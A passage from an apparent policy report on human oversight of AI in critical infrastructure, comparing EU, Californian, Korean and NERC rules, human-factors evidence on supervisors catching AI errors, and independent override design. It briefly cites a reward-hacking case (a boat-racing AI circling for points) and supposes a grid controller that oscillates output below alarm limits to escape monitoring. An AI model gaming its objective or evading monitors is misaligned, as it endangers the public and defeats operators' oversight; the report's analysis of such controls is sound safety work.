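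For infrastructure, Article 14 is best read as requiring live monitoring with the power to intervene. A provider might argue that periodic review is enough for a low-risk system, since "the period in which they are in use" could mean years of service rather than each minute of operation. That reading is hard to reconcile with points (a) and (e), which require that people be able to deal with anomalies and interrupt the system.

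### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer, here the utility, must use the system as the provider instructs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator lacks authority if they must phone a manager before taking the controller offline, and probably lacks support if they watch twelve waterworks at once.

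Article 26 sets no limit on how many systems one person may supervise, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The EU's data protection supervisor gives more specific advice in EDPS (2025), recommending that organisations give overseers enough time for each review and stable, healthy working conditions, and that they avoid making overseers take the blame when a system fails. Misplaced blame is a real problem for utilities, because a company that assigns one person to watch a system nobody can adequately monitor gains someone to hold responsible without making the public safer.

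The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately. The Act defines these to include a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a blackout that ends after a day may not qualify.

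The duty to suspend assumes that the utility can manage without the AI system. A waterworks that can dose by hand would switch to manual dosing, but one with no other way to set the dose would have to either break the law or stop supplying water. Article 26 contains no separate duty to prepare for suspension, so a deployer could comply with every paragraph until it had to suspend the system, and only then discover that it had no fallback.

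Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. If a vendor runs the model in its own cloud, a utility that wants to review past decisions should make sure its contract gives it access to the logs.

### The unfinished European standard

Neither article specifies how quickly an alarm must reach an operator or how to test whether the operator understands it. This is how the EU normally legislates. The European Ombudsman explains that since 1985 many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards.

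The standard for human oversight is behind schedule, and its drafters have reorganized it at least twice. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, describes a plan for a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. In March 2026, Serbia's standards institute registered a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). By August, Part 3 covered only human oversight. Germany's standards institute published that draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

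The drafters still have to address the comments, and national standards bodies normally hold a formal vote on the final text. The Commission must then cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal before providers who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 14. The oversight duty applies to infrastructure systems from December 2027, which leaves about a year for these steps and for suppliers to redesign their products. In the meantime, suppliers can use a guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

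In the contents list that DIN published, the drafters sort oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The last two are both forms of live monitoring, in which a person either responds to alarms or watches all the time. Prior approval is not a category of its own, and the only heading that clearly refers to it is in the part on biometric identification. The inclusion of retrospective review helps providers argue that some high-risk systems need nothing more.

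Other clauses in the draft address gaps in the Act, covering how much time people have to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and when a provider may leave measures to the deployer. The draft also limits how much risk may remain when the provider does so. A strict limit could stop suppliers from using the manual to pass the whole burden to a small waterworks.

### California's attempt to require prior approval

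California's legislature considered a much stricter rule. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 833, began as a declaration of intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure at all. CalMatters' *SB 833*, a news organisation's record of the bill, traces how it changed from there. In the version of 17 July 2025, a state agency that used AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure would have had to ensure that a human did two things:

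- monitor the system's operations in real time
- review and approve any plan or action the system proposed before execution

Each agency would also have had to designate at least one employee to run the oversight, with yearly training from the state's Department of Technology. That employee would have assessed the systems every year, including for risks of mass casualties or property damage above $500,000, and sent the department a summary.

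The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0, and the Assembly then amended it. But an Assembly committee held the bill in committee on 13 August 2026, and the two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) quotes McNerney's argument for the bill, which was that California had no standard approach to overseeing AI in infrastructure, so safety practices varied by sector. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, argued that trial and error is not an option with such systems and that a single serious incident would cost far more than the oversight. The committee's staff also warned that a learned system may pursue its goal in an unexpected way. They gave the example of an AI system that learned to drive in circles and crash in a boat-racing game because this earned more points than finishing the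 race.

Officials may also not know which AI systems their agencies use. The committee cited a survey in which the Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies about "high-risk" automated decision systems. All 198 that replied said they had none. The survey defined such systems by whether their decisions had legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as access to housing or credit, so a pump controller might not have counted. Even so, the committee found the result hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI in agencies that manage infrastructure. A yearly assessment would have required agencies to check which systems they had.

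The industry's recorded objections had little to do with human oversight. TechNet, a technology trade group, led the opposition to a system for reporting AI incidents in an earlier version of the bill. It argued that reports could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses, that the deadlines were too short and that the bill was vague about who had to report. McNerney agreed to remove the system, and the committee's staff thought this had dealt with the opponents' main concern. It is therefore unclear why the bill stalled.

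The main stronger objection to the oversight rule itself concerns its exception. If an agency's oversight staff determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system", the agency would instead review the system's actions periodically, without needing anyone outside the agency to agree. The test also concerned disruption to the AI system, not to the public service, and almost any approval step disrupts a system bought for its speed. An earlier version limited the exception to existing systems that were critical to state infrastructure and that a pause for human oversight would destabilise.

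The committee's staff defended the broader exception as giving each agency flexibility to suit its circumstances, and some flexibility was necessary. California's transport department has used AI on pilot corridors to adjust traffic signals to live traffic data, and a person could not practically approve each timing change. Prior approval makes much more sense for releasing water from a dam, where a few minutes' delay usually does little harm and a mistake could drown people. The bill's exception would have let an agency avoid prior approval in both cases, whereas an exception based on how quickly an action has to happen and whether it can be undone would have distinguished between them.

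The bill also covered only state agencies. City waterworks and investor-owned power companies would have been exempt, and the state's main grid operator, a nonprofit corporation, probably would have been too. An agency that used the exception would have needed a human to monitor the AI system in real time and later review its actions, but SB 833, unlike Article 14, did not expressly require that person to be able to intervene or stop the system.

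### Human in the loop in the official guidance

The multinational guidance of December 2025 treats passive and active systems differently. It advises putting a passive system's recommendations through the plant's existing approval procedure, which amounts to prior approval. In section 2.4, CISA and its partners cite "safety concerns and latency limitations" as reasons for limiting active control without a human in the loop.

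Latency, or delay, is a strange reason to add a person, because someone who has to read a screen and press a button will be slower than an AI system running in a distant data centre. Such a system may be too slow for some equipment, so the advice makes more sense as a reason to leave the fastest control loops to conventional automation and to use AI where a person has time to intervene.

Section 4.1 is more practical. Where an AI system actively updates control logic, the agencies suggest adding points at which a human must step in, based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state. At the waterworks, the AI system might need approval to set a dose outside the range of 1.5 to 2.5 milligrams per litre. It might also have to hand over to an operator when an independent chlorine monitor's reading differs from its estimate, or when the plant changes to its storm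 procedure. The operator would then make only the most important decisions, perhaps three a day instead of 288.

The agencies also recommend logging the AI system's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, so that a reviewer can tell whether the operator or the AI system raised the dose. They add that human oversight keeps people in practice for emergencies, a benefit Article 14 does not mention. This seems plausible for an operator who regularly sets doses herself, but much less so for one who only watches.

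NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations states that the system operator has the final input. For a tool that recommends which power station should increase its output, this means the operator approves the change before it is made. But this approval can provide very little oversight if the operator clicks "yes" without examining the recommendation.

### South Korea's broader duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding and has been in force since 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields. These include energy supply, the production of drinking water, nuclear facilities and the operation of transport systems. The law has no equivalent of the EU's "safety component", so the dosing controller would probably qualify as high-impact without anyone having to decide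 whether it protects the pipes or the people.

Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires AI businesses that provide high-impact AI, or products and services that use it, to arrange for human management and supervision. It also requires risk management, user protection, record-keeping and, as far as technically possible, explanations of the system's results. The Act leaves the details to a presidential decree. It does not itself specify whether a person must approve actions, watch them or review them later, nor does it list what overseers must be able to do, as Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act does.

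The Korean duty also falls on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A water company that buys a controller for its own plant may count only as a user, because it sells water rather than AI. The supplier would then have to arrange supervision in a control room it does not run. The EU handles this better because Article 26 gives the utility its own duties.

### A controller that acts every four seconds

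Prior approval fails completely for some equipment. Imagine an AI system that controls a large battery to help keep the grid's frequency steady, and sends it a new instruction every four seconds, or 21,600 times a day. If an operator needed 20 seconds to check an instruction, five more would be due before she had finished. The five texts deal with this controller very differently:

| Text | Arrangement in general | What it would mean for the battery controller |
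| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, if the controller is high-risk | Live monitoring with power to intervene, in proportion to risk | The same, provided people have time to react |
| SB 833 (not enacted), if a state agency ran it | Live monitoring and prior approval | Live monitoring and periodic review, under the exception |
| Multinational guidance (voluntary) | Prior approval for passive systems, intervention points for active ones | Thresholds that bring in a person, or no AI in this loop |
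| NERC white paper (voluntary) | Operator has the final input | Final input only on the controller's limits and on whether it runs |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, if high-impact | Human supervision of an unspecified kind | Depends on the decree |

Live monitoring of the battery is a real safeguard only if the operator has time to act before a fault becomes dangerous. Suppose an error of 50 megawatts in the battery's output would cause harm and an alarm sounds at 10 megawatts. The operator's time to react is the remaining 40-megawatt margin, divided by the most the controller can add to the error in one step, multiplied by the time between steps. If the controller acts every 4 seconds and can add at most 1 megawatt per step, she has 40 steps, or 160 seconds. That may be enough for a trained person at her desk. If it can add 10 megawatts per step, she has only 16 seconds, which is too short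 for monitoring to be an effective safeguard.

The supplier's choice of maximum step can therefore determine whether human oversight is possible. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, supports such limits by calling, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override. An engineer could program the 1-megawatt limit into a conventional controller between the AI system and the battery. This would give the operator more time to react, but the slower battery would be less useful for steadying the grid.

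Approving such limits in advance is the closest people can come to approving a fast controller's actions beforehand. Under SB 833, an agency might have argued that its staff had approved a "plan" and that each instruction merely carried it out. The bill's wording was against this, since it required approval of any plan *or action*. Even so, an engineer who spends a day choosing the right limits probably protects the grid better than an operator who approves thousands of instructions.

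The AI system could disturb the grid without breaching any limit or setting off an alarm, by swinging the battery's output up and down by a few megawatts in a particular rhythm. Periodic reviews would have to look for such patterns over minutes or days. At this speed, six months of logs would contain nearly four million instructions, so the reviewer would need software to find the pattern and would have to trust that software too.

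One clause of the European standard concerns cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The standard could let automatic limits replace the human in those cases, or it could require providers to slow the system until a person can keep up. If it accepted any automatic limit, a supplier could comply with Article 14 by selling a system that nobody can supervise while it runs. Accepting none would mean that the Act kept AI out of jobs that conventional relays have long done without a human in the loop. The sensible middle course is to accept only limits that work independently of the AI system and that the deployer can test.

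## Whether human supervisors catch an AI system's errors

Every oversight duty relies on the supervisor to notice an AI system's wrong output, recognise that it is wrong, and act in time to prevent harm. At the waterworks, the operator has to see the chlorine dose climbing, realise that nothing in the incoming water explains it, and act before the water leaves the works. Suppose she notices 90% of wrong doses, recognises 80% of those as wrong, and acts in time on 97% of the ones she recognises. She then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 70%, of the wrong doses, so about 30% get through even though she succeeds at least 80% of the time at each step.

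Supervisors fail to notice errors mainly because of vigilance decline, the loss of attention during a long watch for something rare. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Automation bias, or over-reliance on the system, impairs supervisors' judgement. It can lead them to do nothing because the system raised no alarm (an omission error) or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (a commission error). Supervisors respond late when they lose situation awareness, an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing and where it is heading, because they have to rebuild that picture before they can take over.

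### Noticing what the system missed

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students on simulated air traffic control. Each student had to keep about eight aircraft at a time from passing too close to each other. For half the students, automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher, much like closed-loop AI. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height and left the decision to the student. Over 90 minutes, both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts without warning.

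The two groups of students did not differ significantly in the share they caught of the conflicts the system missed, though earlier research had suggested they would. In a meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found that as automation takes over more of a task, routine work improves but people get worse at stepping in when it fails, a pattern known as the lumberjack effect. The new result doesn't refute this, since the students with more automation were slower to step in, but it gives little support to the idea that people notice more when a system only advises.

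The students' workload and fatigue mattered more. A student's odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. Someone who normally catches 80% would catch about 70% after a one-point rise and 57% after two points. Fatigue also lowered the odds, but by less. In a control room, an emergency raises the operator's workload and also presents the AI system with the conditions least like its training data. Operators are therefore likely to catch the smallest share of errors in emergencies, when the system is most likely to make them.

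Students also caught more of the conflicts the automation missed when they trusted it more than they usually did. In the group's previous experiment, rising trust had made people slower to step in. Because trust had opposite effects in nearly the same task, a utility shouldn't expect much from just telling its operators to be suspicious.

### Knowing that the advice is wrong

The clearest figures on commission errors come from medicine, where researchers can compare each answer with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the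 suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

A second medical experiment found a much smaller effect. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered the accuracy of people reading X-ray images by 4.8 percentage points overall, and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points overall. If those effects held at any error rate, the feedback would improve average accuracy unless the AI was wrong in more than about 74% of cases. AI advice can therefore bias people and still improve their average accuracy. But a water company cannot rely on the average, because the harm from one dangerous dose can outweigh the benefit of thousands of slightly better ones.

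*Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggests that if a supplier tried to meet Article 14's requirement on automation bias with a warning in the manual, it would do little to prevent errors while people are using the AI's advice. Participants classified samples of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one kind of sample. People working unaided misclassified 4% of those samples. With the AI's advice, unwarned people misclassified 35% and warned people 32%. The warning seems to have helped more in a second phase, which tested whether people had taken on the AI's bias. The unwarned group misclassified 24% of such samples and the warned group 15%.

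Fuller explanations also don't necessarily help people catch errors. In the 2023 experiment reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people who saw more of the reasoning behind a system's advice accepted 94% of its correct recommendations, compared with 88% for those who saw less, but they were no better at rejecting wrong ones. Among people who saw the fuller explanations, those with the more reliable system rejected a smaller share of its wrong advice than those with the less reliable one. Adding an explanation panel to a dosing screen may therefore make an operator more willing to accept good doses but no better at spotting bad ones.

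### Acting in time

In the air traffic experiment, students whose automation resolved conflicts itself took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with a conflict the automation missed than students whose automation only highlighted aircraft. Loss of situation awareness is a plausible explanation, though Griffiths and colleagues did not measure it.

How much a 12-second delay matters depends on the equipment. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) studied an AI tool that recommends how to prepare a grid for the sudden loss of a line or transformer. The operating manual for their simulated grid allowed 15 minutes to correct dangerously low voltages and 30 minutes to correct dangerously high ones, so an operator could lose 12 seconds without consequence. With the faster version of the battery controller described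 earlier, the operator would have only 16 seconds in total, and the delay would use up most of them.

Time also affects how well an operator can judge advice. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and much of Germany's, to think aloud as they worked. A day ahead, operators had time to compare plans, but the weather forecasts were too uncertain to commit to one. Close to real time, the problem was clear, but they had little time to study it. An operator reviewing AI advice faces the same trade-off, because she often can't tell that a recommendation is wrong until events make the error obvious, when she may have only minutes to act.

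### One error in 1,000 recommendations

Suppose the dosing system only gives advice, and an operator reviews each recommendation. The AI system errs in 1 of 1,000. The operator catches 70% of its errors and wrongly rejects 2% of its good advice. For 100,000 recommendations, or about a year's worth, the results are:

| | Wrong advice | Good advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations | 100 | 99,900 |
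| Operator rejects | 70 | 1,998 |
| Operator accepts | 30 | 97,902 |

The operator misses 30 errors and catches 70, but she also rejects 1,998 good recommendations, so only 3.4% of her rejections are correct. As with the dosing detector's false alarms, this happens because real errors are rare, with 999 good recommendations for every bad one.

The operator's review is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong dose does more than 28.5 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is probably true for chlorine, because a needless rejection may only leave the previous dose in place for another five minutes. It is less clear that wrong approvals do so much more harm on a power grid, where rejecting a sound instruction could leave a line overloaded.

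The larger difficulty is that experience gives the operator good reason to object less often, because nearly every time she investigates, the AI system turns out to have been right. Under the simplest form of signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, an operator with the same skill who cut her false rejections from 2% to 0.2% would catch only about 38% of the errors. She would make about 200 false rejections a year instead of 1,998, but would miss 62 errors instead of 30.

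A manager could easily mistake this for improvement. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 98% for the operator in the table. The problem also grows as the AI system gets better. If it erred in 1 of 10,000 recommendations and the operator's two rates stayed the same, she would miss only three errors but make about 285 false rejections for every correct one. The public would be safer, but her work would seem even more pointless to her, and in practice her catch rate would probably fall.

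The experiments do not reproduce these conditions, because errors were frequent enough to give people good reason to keep looking for them. The automation in the air traffic study missed one conflict in five, and three in ten of the later suggestions to the radiologists were wrong.

### From students to licensed operators

Research with professionals is closer to real control rooms, but it has rarely counted how many errors they catch:

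| Study | Participants | AI or automation errors | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 204 students | 6 of 30 conflicts | Share caught and time taken |
| Borghini and colleagues | 20 professional air traffic controllers | One 8-minute phase of malfunctions | Performance ratings, reaction times, brain activity |
| Viebahn and colleagues | All 8 senior operators using a grid tool | None | Completion of tasks, ease of use, workload, trust |
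| Wenskovitch and colleagues | One participant in a replica grid control room | Not controlled | Time taken, effect on the grid, workload, trust |

TenneT's GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision aids in a grid operator's control room, recommends ways to prevent overloaded lines during the next 24 hours. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, watched all eight of its users work through 11 small tasks, and no one failed any of them. Three operators then gave it a usability score of 92 out of 100 and reported almost no workload. These results show that the tool is easy to use, which could also make its bad advice easy to follow. The test did not measure whether people can supervise the tool, because it included no case in which the AI system gave poor advice, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge.

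Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, exposed professional controllers to faulty automation. In the last third of a 24-minute simulation, the software marked some conflicts as managed when it had done nothing about them. This is a very good test of supervision, but the performance measure is less useful. The researchers divided an expert's rating of each controller by the controller's self-rating, then divided the result by the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question. If two controllers answered equally fast, one rated 3 by the expert and 2 by themselves would outscore one rated 5 by both. Controllers can therefore score higher by rating themselves lower as well as by performing better, and the score doesn't show how many of the false "managed" labels anyone noticed.

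Wenskovitch and colleagues designed a better measure for grid work. Their one participant solved each of seven problems twice, once with the AI tool and once without it, on different days. They recorded how long each solution took, how many changes it made to the grid, and how far equipment remained outside its limits. The last measure would show whether following bad advice had left the grid in a worse state. The study is best read as a trial of the method, because with only one participant, nobody can separate the tool's effect from that person's habits or from what they remembered of a problem the second time.

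Evidence from professionals is also scarce for process plants and railways. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) simulated a formaldehyde plant with four groups of 23 people, one of which had AI support. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) recruited participants from a university's volunteer pool. They judged the AI system's performance but were not in charge of a train.

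How far the student results apply to licensed operators is therefore a matter of judgement. Licensed operators may do better than the students because they know their own plant, work with colleagues, and often have other instruments that would contradict a wrong output. They may do worse because they also work nights and may supervise a system for months before it makes a serious error. The pattern probably carries over. Very experienced radiologists still followed wrong advice, though less often than beginners. In older simulator experiments, a reliable aid improved the work of experienced air traffic controllers, but when the aid was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without it. The size of the effects may differ for licensed operators, so a utility has no basis for assuming that its operators will catch 70% of errors, or for using the 12-second delay as a design figure.

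### Green's case against oversight rules

If supervisors are this unreliable, rules that depend on them might do harm. Ben Green made the standard case for this view in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 policies. Green argued that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the employee assigned to oversee them. Green wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review that justification.

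The first premise fits most of the experiments above, but it doesn't establish the conclusion on its own. An operator who catches 70 of 100 errors is unreliable but still well worth having. Oversight does harm when someone accepts a worse AI system because a person is watching it. Suppose the waterworks will tolerate at most 30 wrong doses a year. A supplier whose system makes 100 errors a year can claim to meet that limit only by assuming that the operator catches at least 70% of them. If she catches only 40%, 60 wrong doses reach customers, and the waterworks might have been safer under a rule that banned the system or required a better one.

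How often this happens depends on the details of the rule. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a human approval step does not change an AI system's classification, so a supplier can't escape the AI Act's other requirements by adding a nominal supervisor. That answers part of Green's objection, but a small waterworks that cannot staff the oversight measures its supplier leaves it to carry out would be in the position Green describes.

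Green was writing about government algorithms, many of which help officials make decisions about people. A judge who follows a risk score and jails a defendant never finds out whether that person would have reoffended. Infrastructure operators can often check an AI system's output against physical measurements within minutes, for example by testing the chlorine level at a water plant, so they have a much better chance of catching errors than most of the officials Green had in mind.

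### Information, time, authority and motive

That advantage exists only if the operator has information that doesn't come from the AI system. Suppose an independent chlorine monitor flags 95% of the wrong recommendations once the dose begins to change, and also flags 0.1% of the good ones. In a year it raises 95 true flags and about 100 false ones. Nearly half of its flags are correct, compared with 3.4% of the operator's own rejections, and she has fewer than four a week to investigate. The monitor now detects most of the errors, but she still has to find out which instrument is wrong and decide what to do. The monitor must also be independent of the AI system. If they share a sensor, a dirty probe will give both the same wrong reading, and the operator will see no discrepancy.

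GridOptions shows the operator evidence for and against several options, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject. Koster and colleagues say that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The design is sensible because it gives the operator a reason to compare options before she approves one. But the TenneT evaluation included no poor advice, so it could not test the claim. The evidence the operator sees also comes entirely from GridOptions, so comparing the options will not reveal whether the tool has left out the best one or calculated a line's load wrongly.

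For urgent problems, Koster and colleagues propose that the operator first set limits, such as a region and a five-minute deadline, and then let the AI system search within them. The operator would do some of the thinking before the recommendation arrives and have fewer possibilities to check afterwards.

In its air traffic example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for effective oversight, lets controllers accept a recommendation, change it, or replace it with their own judgement. Controllers also treat false alerts and implausible predictions as cumulative evidence, so they may trust the system less as a shift goes on. Supervisors can have the power to switch the system off. But the final input that NERC's white paper gives the system operator is of little use if her only information comes from the AI system or she has only a few seconds to give it.

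Motive is the easiest of the four to overlook. An operator who has to explain 1,998 needless rejections a year, but never hears about the 30 errors she accepted, will learn to approve more. A company can change that by not penalising reasonable rejections, but it also has to give her something to find. *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, 2025) explores adding fictional aircraft to the traffic on a controller's screen to keep her vigilant.

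The waterworks could do much the same by mixing 200 deliberately wrong recommendations into a year's advice and blocking them from reaching the pump. If the operator caught 140, her true catch rate for such errors would probably be between 64% and 76%. She would also make fewer than ten false rejections for every correct one, down from 28.5, so looking for errors would seem less futile. The catch rate would be too optimistic if the engineers' invented errors were easier to spot than the AI system's own, and the works would have to suspend the tests during an emergency. Even so, this is the kind of evidence Green wanted agencies to produce before relying on a supervisor. TenneT could collect it from its eight users by adding bad advice to the tasks they have already done.

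## Override: the authority and the means to take control back

An operator who recognises that an AI system has set the wrong chlorine dose needs the authority to overrule it, a technical channel that carries her command to the equipment, and enough time for the command to work before the harm occurs. One of these can't make up for the lack of another. She may hesitate to use a working switch if her manager has told her to leave the AI system alone, and her manager's full backing won't help if the only switch is at an unstaffed pumping station an hour's drive away.

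### Authority to overrule the system

Under Article 14(4)(d) of the EU AI Act, overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This wording is broad enough that a dosing controller that accepted manual settings only after detecting a fault in itself would not comply, because the operator could not overrule it on her own judgement.

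Reversing an output does not always reverse its effect. For example, putting the dose back to 2 milligrams per litre does not remove the overdosed water already in the mains. The power to reverse an output therefore cannot replace prior approval for actions that nobody can undo.

Article 14 sets out what the provider's system must allow people to do. Under Article 26, the operator's employer gives her permission to do it. Neither article protects her from blame if she stops a system that turns out to have been working properly.

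The North American standards focus on human operators and do not mention AI. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre who operates the grid, or directs its operation, in real time. TOP-001-6, the current version of NERC's *Transmission Operations*, places duties on the companies that employ these operators. Each transmission company must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by issuing Operating Instructions. The glossary defines these as commands from operating personnel to change or preserve the state of equipment.

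Power station operators and local distribution companies must obey these instructions unless they physically cannot, or unless obeying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. These exceptions do not include a conflicting recommendation from software, so if a system operator orders a power station to cut its output by 100 megawatts, the station must comply even if its AI system has calculated that a different schedule would be better for the grid.

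However, the exception for physical impossibility could excuse a weakness that the owner had built into the plant. A future power station might accept settings only from its AI system, as the dosing pump did in the example of oversight without override. If that system froze, the station's operator could truthfully report being unable to comply, and NERC would excuse the failure.

An Operating Instruction is a command from operating personnel, so an AI recommendation becomes one only when a person issues it. A setting that software sends straight to a power station does not clearly qualify, so the duty to follow it would have to come from a contract or market rule.

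TOP-001 also gives system operators authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control equipment and monitoring tools. For example, an operator could refuse to let a vendor take an AI monitoring tool offline during a storm. But this authority does not expressly let the operator switch the tool off. A vendor that swapped in a retrained model without interrupting the service might also say that no outage or maintenance had taken place, even though the tool's advice could be quite different afterward.

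A second standard, COM-002-4, governs how people pass on instructions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved it in an order, *Communications Reliability Standards*, which describes its main elements as predefined protocols, training, yearly assessments and three-part communication. In three-part communication, one person gives an instruction, the other repeats it, and the first confirms that the repetition is correct. The emergency rule in NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* applies to spoken instructions from one person to another.

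This procedure catches mishearing. When an operator reads out an AI-drafted instruction, the repetition confirms that the power station heard "400 megawatts", but not that 400 was the right number. A second experienced person does hear the instruction, however, and may question it. Instructions sent by data link do not get even that check.

The most drastic override on a grid is to disconnect customers. EOP-011-4 requires transmission companies to plan for manual load shedding, in which an operator orders supply cut to some areas, and to be able to do it fast enough for the emergency. According to *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), the provisions for manual load shedding took effect on 1 October 2024, and those for automatic schemes that respond to low voltage or frequency take effect on 1 April 2027.

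Companies must also keep the circuits on the manual list separate, as far as they can, from the circuits that automatic relays disconnect. Otherwise, an operator who needs to shed 300 megawatts may get only 200 because relays have already disconnected the circuits on her list that carried the other 100.

"Operator-controlled" specifies who gives the command but not what equipment transmits it. System operators normally open circuit breakers through SCADA. If a company added an AI system to that path to choose which districts to cut off, the operator would keep her full legal authority but could use it only while that software was working.

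### A channel that does not run through the AI system

Article 14(4)(e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state. The article does not specify where the button must be or what it must be connected to, so a menu item in the AI system's own dashboard could qualify.

At the waterworks, the operator might use such a menu item by clicking "manual" and typing in a dose. The dashboard would pass her request to the AI software, which would stop sending its own settings and forward hers to the PLC, the small computer that runs the pump. If the AI software has frozen, her request won't reach the PLC. If it has a bug, the screen may show "manual" while the software keeps sending its own doses. If the software runs in the vendor's cloud, a broken internet connection will also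 block her request.

An independent channel avoids these problems. A switch on the pump's cabinet could disconnect the AI system's signal and connect a dial, so that the dose no longer depended on the AI software.

The difference can be large even when both channels are reliable. Suppose each fails once in 100 attempts for reasons of its own, such as a worn contact or a lost connection. Suppose also that the software channel shares a server with the AI system, and that 20% of the AI system's dangerous faults disable the channel too. During a dangerous fault, the software override then fails with a probability of 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.01), or about 21%, compared with 1% for the switch.

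Routine tests would not reveal this, because they would be done while the AI system was working normally. A technician who tried both overrides every month would find that each worked about 99 times in 100. To measure the 21%, the works would have to test the override while the AI software was frozen or sending wrong values.

An override also has to last. Suppose the operator lowers the dose to 2 milligrams per litre, but the AI system recalculates every five minutes and raises it back to 3. She would have to override it 12 times an hour. The system should stay in manual until a person returns it to automatic, and the screen should show the pump's actual mode, based on a signal from the pump.

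Other industries have long required this kind of separation. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, generally calls for emergency shutdown equipment to be separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day. It also requires a manual way to operate the final valves or breakers without going through the safety computer, unless the plant's safety specification directs otherwise.

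Nuclear regulators went further because they worried that one software error could disable several identical computers at once. A policy that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1993 requires plants with digital safety systems to have displays and controls in the main control room that let operators start critical safety functions by hand. These must be independent of the safety computers and use different technology. In 2023 the commission began to let applicants use risk analysis to justify how much of this diversity a plant needs. The reasoning behind the policy applies well to AI, because a second copy of a model provides no protection against an error that both copies have learned.

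An independent override adds a switch and wiring that need maintenance, and a technician can leave a pump on "hand" by mistake, which takes it out of automatic control for days. A software override works from the control room, so nobody has to drive to the pump, and it can match the new setting to the old one, whereas a switch may make the dose jump. It makes sense to use the software override for everyday corrections and keep an independent one for when the software is the problem. Small plants can probably afford both, since a selector switch costs much less than a second computer system.

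### The failures that the rules assume

Under Article 14(4)(a), overseers are expected to deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Article 15 adds that systems should be resilient to errors, faults and attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their behaviour. The two articles cover most of what could go wrong, but no single override works against all of it.

The stop button suits a sudden fault, such as a frozen program or an absurd output. It helps much less with drift, where a model slowly gets worse as a sensor ages or the river water changes, because nobody sees a reason to press it.

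A software override is hard to trust during an outside attack, because an intruder who controls the AI server may also control the screen with the stop button. An attacker could also use the override to cause an outage, without tampering with the model, by sending a false stop command to a controller that the grid depends on. A remote override therefore needs as much protection as the AI system itself.

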